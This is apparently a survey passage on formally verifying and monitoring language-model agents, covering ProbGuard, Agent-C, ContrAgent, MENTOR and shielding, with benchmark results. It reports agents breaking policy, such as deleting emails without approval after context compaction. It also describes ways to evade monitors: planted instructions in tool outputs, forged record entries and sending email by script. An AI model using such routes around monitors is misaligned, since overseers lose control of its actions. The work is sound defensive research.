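In all 18 runs on three tasks, the first network already achieved the best possible probability of success. The largest environment in the experiments had 16,496 states, and the networks had at most two layers of 32 neurons.

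A further experiment showed that the check was still necessary. A taxi had to complete two jobs and, until it had done so, never carry a passenger with less than 4 units of fuel. One network satisfied this requirement with probability 1, although it chose an optimal action in only 38% of the states. After the language model corrected it with a list of optimal actions, it chose optimally in 98.4% of the states but satisfied the requirement with probability 0. One round of feedback from Storm fixed this. Accuracy counts all states equally, but a single wrong action in a state the controller usually visits can be enough to break a rule.

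These controllers have no memory and see the full state, but similar checks work for small finite-memory controllers, such as those Lexpop extracts. Supplying the environment model is still the hard part.

### Checking text a few tokens at a time

*Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) checks generated text instead of an agent's actions. The program starts from a given phrase and builds a tree of possible continuations, in which each branch is a Markov chain state. At each step it keeps only the most likely tokens, up to a set total probability or a maximum number, and puts the others into one "rest" state.

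In one test, the program looked for gendered words in the five tokens after "The player won because". For Mistral 7B, the tree had about 260,000 states and took more than six hours to build and another seven to check. The probability that the text leaned towards male words was 3.65%.

This figure is exact for the reduced tree but only a lower bound for the model, because the program stopped adding tokens at each step once they covered 80% of the probability. Over five steps, the tree may cover as little as 0.8⁵, or 33%, and less if the program reached its 15-token limit first. With 33% coverage, the true probability could be as high as 71%. The omitted tokens may matter much less in practice. In a two-token test with Gemma 2B, keeping up to 32,000 tokens per step instead of 9 raised the result only from 0.4% to 0.5%.

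### Learning a Markov chain from an agent's behaviour

If nobody can write down a model, a program can try to learn one from recorded runs. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) does this for a monitor that warns of violations before they happen. Earlier versions of the system were called Pro2Guard.

To build the abstraction, an expert first chooses a few yes-or-no facts that matter for the safety rule. For a household robot that must not leave the stove on while it is away, these could be "stove on", "robot in the kitchen" and "away too long". Three facts give at most eight abstract states, and the model omits everything else about the robot and the house.

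**Learning.** The program then counts transitions in the recorded runs. For example, if 31 of 184 transitions from "stove off, robot in the kitchen" turn the stove on, the estimate is 16.8%. To avoid treating rare events as impossible, the program can add 1 to the count of every transition that the expert considers possible:

P̂(j | i) = (nᵢⱼ + 1) / (nᵢ + kᵢ),

where nᵢⱼ counts moves from i to j, nᵢ counts all moves from i, and kᵢ is the number of possible next states.

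**Monitoring.** During a run, PRISM calculates the probability that the agent will stay safe, given the current abstract state. If that probability falls below a threshold, the monitor stops the agent or adds a warning to its prompt.

In tests with a household agent built on GPT-4o mini, 41% of runs without a monitor were unsafe and 59% completed the task. With warnings at a threshold of 0.9, 14% of runs were unsafe and 48% completed the task. Stopping the agent at the same threshold reduced unsafe runs to 2.6%, but only 10% of runs completed the task.

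### How many recorded runs are enough

Wang, Poskitt and colleagues also give a statistical bound. The aim is that, with confidence 1 − δ, the learned chain's probability of staying safe lies within ε of the true one. The proof has three steps:

- Enough visits to a state make its estimated transition probabilities accurate to within ε/B, with a failure chance of at most δ/|S|.
- An error of that size in the transition probabilities changes the final result by at most B times as much, which is ε.
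- Adding up the failure chances over all |S| states gives at most δ.

The number B measures how strongly small errors in the transition probabilities can affect the final result. Each state i needs at least

nᵢ ≥ (1.1·B)² · (2/ε²) · ln(2|S|/δ) · [¼ − (maxⱼ |½ − nᵢⱼ/nᵢ| − ⅔ε)²]

visits. The last factor is at most ¼. With four states, B = 1, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, about 310 visits to each state are always enough. Doubling B quadruples this number.

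For the household tasks, B was between 1 and 481, and the bound required between 530 and 100,000 runs. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues also tested a self-driving system, for which B was at least ten million because the car stays in the same abstract state more than 99.9% of the time. For that system, they used a weaker bound that needs only 185 to 1,016 runs but treats transitions that never occurred as impossible.

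The bound doesn't apply to the experiments because they used 30 runs per task, though their results are still evidence that the monitor helps. An event that happens in 9.5% of runs has a 5% chance of never appearing in 30 runs. In the driving experiments, false alarms were common at higher thresholds. The monitor flagged no safe drives at a threshold of 0.3, 75% at 0.5 and all of them at 0.7.

### What the bound assumes about the future

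The bound assumes that the current abstract state alone determines the probabilities of what happens next. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues acknowledge that the bound doesn't cover errors from a poor abstraction.

The email experiment shows how this can go wrong. Suppose the abstraction records whether the user has approved the deletions, but not whether the agent's context still contains the instruction to wait. Without approval, the agent deleted emails in 0% of sessions before compaction and 30% afterwards. If half the recorded runs come from before compaction and half from after, the learned chain gives a deletion probability of 15%. More runs make this estimate more precise, but it remains too high before compaction and half the true value afterwards. Adding "instruction still in the context" to the abstraction would fix this error, but someone must first recognize that it matters.

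Future runs also have to resemble the recorded ones. By default, the program samples its training inputs uniformly, but real users don't choose inputs that way. A model update changes the transition probabilities, and so can an attacker who has studied the monitor. The monitor's warnings also change them, because the warnings are meant to make the agent behave differently than it did in the recorded runs.

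Rules without a time limit are also hard to learn to satisfy. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (2021) shows that a program can learn a nearly optimal controller from a number of samples polynomial in the size of the environment and the required accuracy only for LTL formulas that can always be decided within some fixed number of steps. For any other formula, the result can depend on a transition too rare to appear in the samples, much as a false report rate of 1 in 10,000 lowers the backup agent's long-run success from 1 to 0.

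Extra knowledge can make up for this. *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-regular Objectives in MDPs* (2023) describes methods that assume a known graph of possible transitions or a known smallest positive transition probability. For example, if every possible transition has a probability of at least 1%, 299 visits to a state give at least a 95% chance of seeing any particular transition from it. With enough visits to every state, a program can recover the graph and run the recurrent-class test. For a language model that samples from 100,000 tokens, the smallest probability may be far too small for this to help.

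A time limit makes the problem manageable again. For a rule such as "delete nothing without approval in the first 1,000 steps", an engineer can record independent runs of that length and count the violations. If 300 runs contain none, the violation rate is below 1% with 95% confidence. This method needs no abstraction or Markov assumption, but the bound applies after deployment only if the agent and the mix of tasks stay the same.

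## Enforcing temporal rules while a language-model agent runs

An engineer who can't analyse a language-model agent in advance can still check each action before it happens. A monitor between the agent and its tools compares every proposed tool call with a list of rules and blocks any call that would break one. According to the survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), temporal logic has become the dominant language for specifying what such agents must do.

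A monitor avoids two of the difficulties of verifying the agent itself. It keeps its own record of tool calls and their results, so compacting the agent's context can't erase a rule or the facts the rule depends on. It also doesn't need a model of how the agent chooses its calls. A language model that samples from its full distribution always has some chance of proposing a forbidden call, but the monitor blocks the call before it runs. A safety rule about tool calls therefore holds on every run, even if the provider replaces the model.

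### From a rule to a blocked call

A shop's policy requires its customer-service agent to confirm who the customer is before doing anything else. For reading orders, the simplest version in LTL is

(¬read order) W authenticate.

This version is too weak, because a customer who has authenticated could then see anyone's order. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, a system whose rules can also compare the data in different calls. Its version of the rule is roughly that before the agent calls `get_order_details` for an order, it must have called `find_user_id_by_email`, and that call must have returned the ID of the user who owns the order. Agent-C reads the owner's ID from the shop's database.

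In one test, the customer Sofia Li wants to return a camera and gives her order number. Agent-C handles a premature attempt to read the order as follows:

1. The model proposes `get_order_details`. Agent-C's record of the run is still empty.
2. Agent-C looks up the order's owner and adds the proposed call to the record provisionally.
3. A solver, a program that searches for values that make a logical formula true, looks for a continuation of this record that satisfies the rule. None exists, because no later call can supply an earlier authentication.
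4. Agent-C discards the call, and the model generates another.
5. The model proposes `find_user_id_by_email`. This time a suitable continuation exists, so the call runs and returns the customer's ID.
6. The model proposes `get_order_details` again. The ID matches the owner's, so the call runs.

If the customer had asked for someone else's order, the last step would have failed. When Kamath and colleagues ran the same test with DynaGuard, a language model that judges each call against a policy written in English, the agent immediately read the order and disclosed its details.

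### Agent-C's results

With open models, Agent-C works inside the generation process. If the solver rejects a call, the model goes back to the start of the tool name and makes the same choice less likely. Commercial providers don't reveal all token probabilities, so with their models Agent-C must resend the whole request. After a fixed number of failed attempts, it gives the model an error message instead of running a call.

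Kamath and colleagues used 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks from an existing benchmark, in which a second language model plays the customer. They added 17 adversarial tasks in each domain, where the customer wants something that the policy forbids, such as a refund to a different account. Across all 199 tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the rules 77.4% of the time without a guard, and GPT-5 83.7%. With Agent-C, both reached 100%.

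| Model and domain | Followed the rules, ordinary tasks, no guard | Followed the rules, adversarial tasks, no guard | Completed, no guard | Completed, Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, retail | 93.0% | 23.5% | 76.5% | 80.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0% | 47.1% | 42.0% | 43.5% |
| GPT-5, retail | 91.9% | 70.6% | 71.0% | 73.6% |
| GPT-5, airline | 71.3% | 78.4% | 38.0% | 42.8% |

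The last two columns cover only ordinary tasks. A task counts as completed only if the agent also followed the rules, so preventing a violation can raise the completion figure even if the agent does the rest of the task no better. Both models date from 2025, and newer ones may break fewer rules without a guard.

The comparison with other guards uses only Qwen3, a family of smaller open models from the same year. One of these guards, AgentSpec, lets developers write rules with a trigger, conditions and a response. The results below are for the 32-billion-parameter model on retail tasks. "Harm" means the agent broke a rule and carried out the adversarial customer's goal.

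| Guard | Followed the rules, ordinary tasks | Completed, ordinary tasks | Followed the rules, adversarial tasks | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7% | 25.5% | 70.6% | 13.7% |
| DynaGuard | 77.1% | 9.6% | 66.7% | 19.6% |
| AgentSpec | 84.1% | 37.4% | 98.0% | 2.0% |
| Agent-C | 100% | 53.3% | 100% | 0% |

DynaGuard made the agent follow the rules more often on ordinary tasks, but it also stopped most of those tasks from succeeding. AgentSpec did much better. On airline tasks, it completed slightly more than Agent-C (38.7% against 35.8%) but followed the rules only 79.3% of the time. Kamath and colleagues wrote the AgentSpec rules, so part of its shortfall may come from those rules rather than from the system.

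Kamath and colleagues prove that every call Agent-C lets through keeps the run compatible with the rules, as long as no other process changes the tools' data during the run. If the test applies the same rules, this proof explains Agent-C's perfect scores. It guarantees full conformance, and therefore zero harm, since harm requires a broken rule. The completion rates are more informative because the proof doesn't rule out a drop in them.

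### Verdicts on unfinished runs

A monitor has to evaluate a run before it is over. ContrAgent, the system by Xiao and colleagues that monitors tool calls with finite automata, classifies each rule as permanently satisfied, permanently violated, satisfied for now or violated for now. Later steps could still change the last two results.

| What has happened so far | "Authenticate before reading an order" | "Every request is eventually answered" |
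|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Satisfied for now | Satisfied for now |
| The customer makes a request | Satisfied for now | Violated for now |
| The agent then authenticates the customer | Permanently satisfied | Violated for now |
| The agent then answers | Permanently satisfied | Satisfied for now |
| The agent instead reads an order before authenticating | Permanently violated | Violated for now |

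ContrAgent blocks a call only if the call would make a violation permanent. If it blocked every call that left a request unanswered, the agent couldn't look anything up before answering.

Each ContrAgent rule is a contract with two parts, an assumption about the environment and a guarantee that the agent must keep. For example, the assumption may be that a policy service supplies valid refund limits, and the guarantee may be that the agent stays within them. A separate automaton tracks each part, so an engineer can tell whether the agent or its environment was at fault.

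To save time, ContrAgent keeps a formula for what the rest of the run must satisfy and simplifies it after each action, instead of building these automata in full. As a result, it can detect a violation late. Suppose an agent must eventually email every file it opens, but must never send an email after opening a file. Once it opens a file, the remaining formula is F email ∧ G ¬email. No run can satisfy this formula, but simplifying it one step at a time doesn't reveal the contradiction. The monitor would allow the call that opens the file, block the email, and report a failure when the session ends. A solver that considers both requirements together can reject the call that opens the file.

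### Why stopping a run can't make an agent answer

Fred Schneider, who defined safety and liveness with Bowen Alpern in 1985, later worked out what a monitor can enforce if it can only stop a run. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) starts from the fact that such a monitor sees only the steps so far. The run might end at any moment, so the monitor can't allow an unacceptable beginning just because later steps might repair it. It must also reject every bad run after finitely many steps. Any rule that meets both conditions is a safety property.

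A monitor can't enforce the rule "every request is eventually answered" by stopping the agent. An agent that receives a request and then does other things forever breaks the rule, but at every point it could still answer, so the monitor never has a reason to stop it. Stopping it wouldn't help either, because a stopped agent doesn't answer requests. In Schneider's example, a seller has taken a customer's money. A monitor can prevent the seller from doing anything else before delivering, but it can't make the seller deliver.

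A deadline turns the rule into a safety property. If the agent must answer within five steps, the monitor can allow four other steps and then block everything except an answer. An agent that still doesn't answer never takes a fifth step, so it doesn't break the rule, but the customer gets no answer. This weak form of enforcement fails if the deadline is five minutes, because time keeps passing while the monitor blocks the agent.

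The end of a session also reveals missing answers, because "violated for now" becomes a final violation when the session closes. ContrAgent reminds the agent of its open obligations at that point and records a failure if it doesn't fulfil them. *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) treats ending the session as a tool call that the monitor can refuse. The monitor refuses it while the agent has open obligations, and suggests a call that would bring the agent closer to fulfilling them. To avoid trapping the agent, it lets the session end after a set number of calls, which was 25 in one of the benchmarks. It can't keep a session open if the system crashes or the customer closes the window.

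Monitors with other powers can enforce some liveness properties. For example, a monitor that can send an answer itself doesn't need the agent to cooperate. Another option is to check the plan before the agent starts. *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes CaMeLoT, a system that turns a complete plan into a finite set of states and transitions and checks them against temporal rules. This kind of check can reject a plan that ends without an answer, but getting an answer still depends on the agent carrying out the plan and the tools working.

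### ContrAgent's tests

ContrAgent builds on open-source software from the company Sponsio Labs, which two of the paper's three authors, Xiao and Liu, list as an affiliation. The paper reports tests on four benchmarks, but only one of the tests involved a running agent.

That test covered standard procedures in seven customer-service domains, with 40 tasks each. The agent used Gemini 2.5 Flash, another 2025 model.

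| Method | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked | Extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No procedure given | 91% | 32% | None |
| Procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.9 s |
| Second language model checks each call | 24% | 98% | 1.3 s |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.14 s |

With a weaker model, the share of forbidden tasks blocked fell from 94% to 45% when the procedure was only in the prompt, but stayed at 98% with ContrAgent.

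The other three tests replayed recorded runs:

- **Planted instructions.** Across 22 models, attackers who had hidden instructions in tool outputs succeeded in 18.0% of runs. ContrAgent would have reduced this to 5.3%. It took its list of legitimate recipients and targets partly from the benchmark's reference solutions, which a real deployment wouldn't have. A version that learned its rules from the attacks themselves reached 1.7%, but the researchers tested it on the same attacks.
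- **Risky behaviour.** ContrAgent identified 87% of the unsafe runs in a set of 571, and 97% of the runs it flagged were unsafe.
- **Procedure and outcome.** Claude 3.7 completed between 25% and 60% of tasks on all four attempts, depending on the domain, but never without breaking a rule at least once. Most of this came from a rule against writing to the user and calling a tool in the same turn. Without that rule, it completed between 19% and 59% of tasks on all four attempts with no violation.

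Replays can't show what the agent would have done after being blocked. It might have found a permitted way to finish the task, or another way to cause harm.

ContrAgent took a median of 0.1 to 0.6 milliseconds to check a call. A classifier that looks for planted instructions takes about 50 milliseconds per call, and a filter that uses a language model takes about 500. ContrAgent's checking time doesn't grow with the length of the run, because it never rereads its record.

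### What 100% conformance leaves open

**The rules may be wrong.** Agent-C's refund policy allows refunds to the original payment method or to an existing gift card in the customer's account. Kamath and colleagues' formula for this policy accepts any payment ID that contains the text "gift_card". Unless another rule or the refund tool prevents it, the agent could send the money to someone else's gift card and still conform perfectly to the formula. The authentication rule is also weak, because anyone who knows Sofia Li's email address can satisfy it.

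**Rules may be missing.** ContrAgent's contracts caught about 75% of 5,435 recorded unsafe runs from the customer-service benchmark. Correcting the fact with the most influence on its verdicts raised this by only 0.3 percentage points, so Xiao and colleagues attribute the remaining misses to gaps in the contracts. Language models can help write the rules. In MENTOR, one model translates a manual into formulas, another invents test runs, and a program compares their verdicts. Anand and colleagues point out that agreement doesn't prove that the formulas capture the manual.

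**A monitor's input may lack the facts a rule depends on.** *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) tested five general rules of the form "no risky action without earlier approval" on recorded runs. The rules flagged 70.1% of successful attacks, but also 29.3% of ordinary runs. In the banking tasks, they flagged 79.2% of ordinary runs. Because the recordings contained no approvals, the temporal part of the rules had no effect, and the monitor flagged every risky action.

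Adding the missing fact to the record helps only if the record is reliable. Kamath and colleagues gave their agents an extra tool that records the customer's confirmation. The agent calls this tool, so the record shows only that the agent reported a confirmation, which is weaker evidence than the customer pressing a button. The monitor also has to cover every route to an action. A rule about the email tool doesn't apply when the agent sends email from a script. Schneider warned that monitored systems in general may have many ways to send a message, some well hidden.

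**Tool outputs may be false.** Some rules allow a payment only if the recipient's details came from a suitable source earlier in the run. An attacker who can write to that part of the record can satisfy the rule. Kekatos and colleagues found that one planted line defeated a simple check of this kind in 94–99% of the runs it would otherwise have flagged. Tying the details to the specific lookup that produced them stopped this attack without increasing false alarms.

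**The agent may never finish.** An agent can follow every safety rule by doing nothing, so enforcing the rules doesn't ensure that it completes its task. Even with Agent-C, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed fewer than half of the airline tasks. Anand and colleagues describe agents that repeat a blocked call until they run out of steps. In one run, DynaGuard blocked 50 calls in a row, including harmless lookups, because it wrongly classified each one as needing the user's confirmation. In another task, a user asked for a business-class flight that the company's travel rules didn't allow. AgentSpec blocked the booking in 13 of 20 runs but didn't suggest economy class, and 5 of the runs ended without any flight.

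MENTOR's suggestions reduce this problem. In simulated banking, the share of tasks completed correctly in all five attempts rose from 0% to 76% for the small model Llama 3.1. For the stronger GPT-5.4 mini, it rose from 62% to 77% in company-operations tasks and from 21% to 40% in retail tasks. This measure is stricter than conformance alone because it counts unfinished tasks as failures.

### Shields that track the hidden state

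All these monitors depend on what the tools report. A shield computed from belief supports can also account for facts that no tool has reported. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) uses a model of the environment to track the belief support, which is the set of states the environment could be in. The shield allows an action only if, whatever the agent observes next, some controller can still meet the requirement with probability 1.

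Suppose the backup agent must never rotate an incomplete backup, and the model guarantees that every backup finishes within ten steps. After waiting ten steps, the belief support contains only "complete", so the shield allows a rotation even though nothing has reported that the backup finished. A monitor that follows only the tool calls couldn't do this without a separate rule, written by an engineer, about waiting ten steps.

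Like other almost-sure guarantees, the shield's guarantee depends on which transitions are possible, not their probabilities. If the agent just has to avoid bad states, extra transitions in the model only make the shield more cautious, but a shield for reaching a target might rely on a route that doesn't exist. The agent also has to keep trying all the allowed actions to be sure of reaching the target, and there is no limit on how long this may take.

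Carr, Junges and colleagues also tested learning agents that received the belief support as an extra input but had no shield. These agents still took unsafe actions during training. An agent can know which states are possible without knowing which of its actions will lead to unsafe states later.

*Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability* (Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu, 2025) limits the number of belief supports by dividing the model into overlapping parts and computing a shield for each. A model with 64 states has up to 1.8 × 10¹⁹ supports, while four parts with 20 states each have about a million per part. The method produced shields for environments about a hundred times larger than earlier model-based methods could handle.

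Nobody can write such a model for an agent that browses the web. MENTOR models a much smaller part of the environment, treating the run as a game in which the agent chooses calls and the tools return one of a few kinds of result. It assumes that every result is true, so if a security scan wrongly reports that a program is clean, MENTOR will let the agent install it.

A shield based on belief supports could account for this error by keeping "infected" among the possible states after a clean scan. But if every scan can be wrong, "infected" stays in the support forever, as "faulty" did in the patch test, so the shield always blocks the installation. To act on such evidence, a monitor has to use probabilities, as ProbGuard does, with some risk of error.
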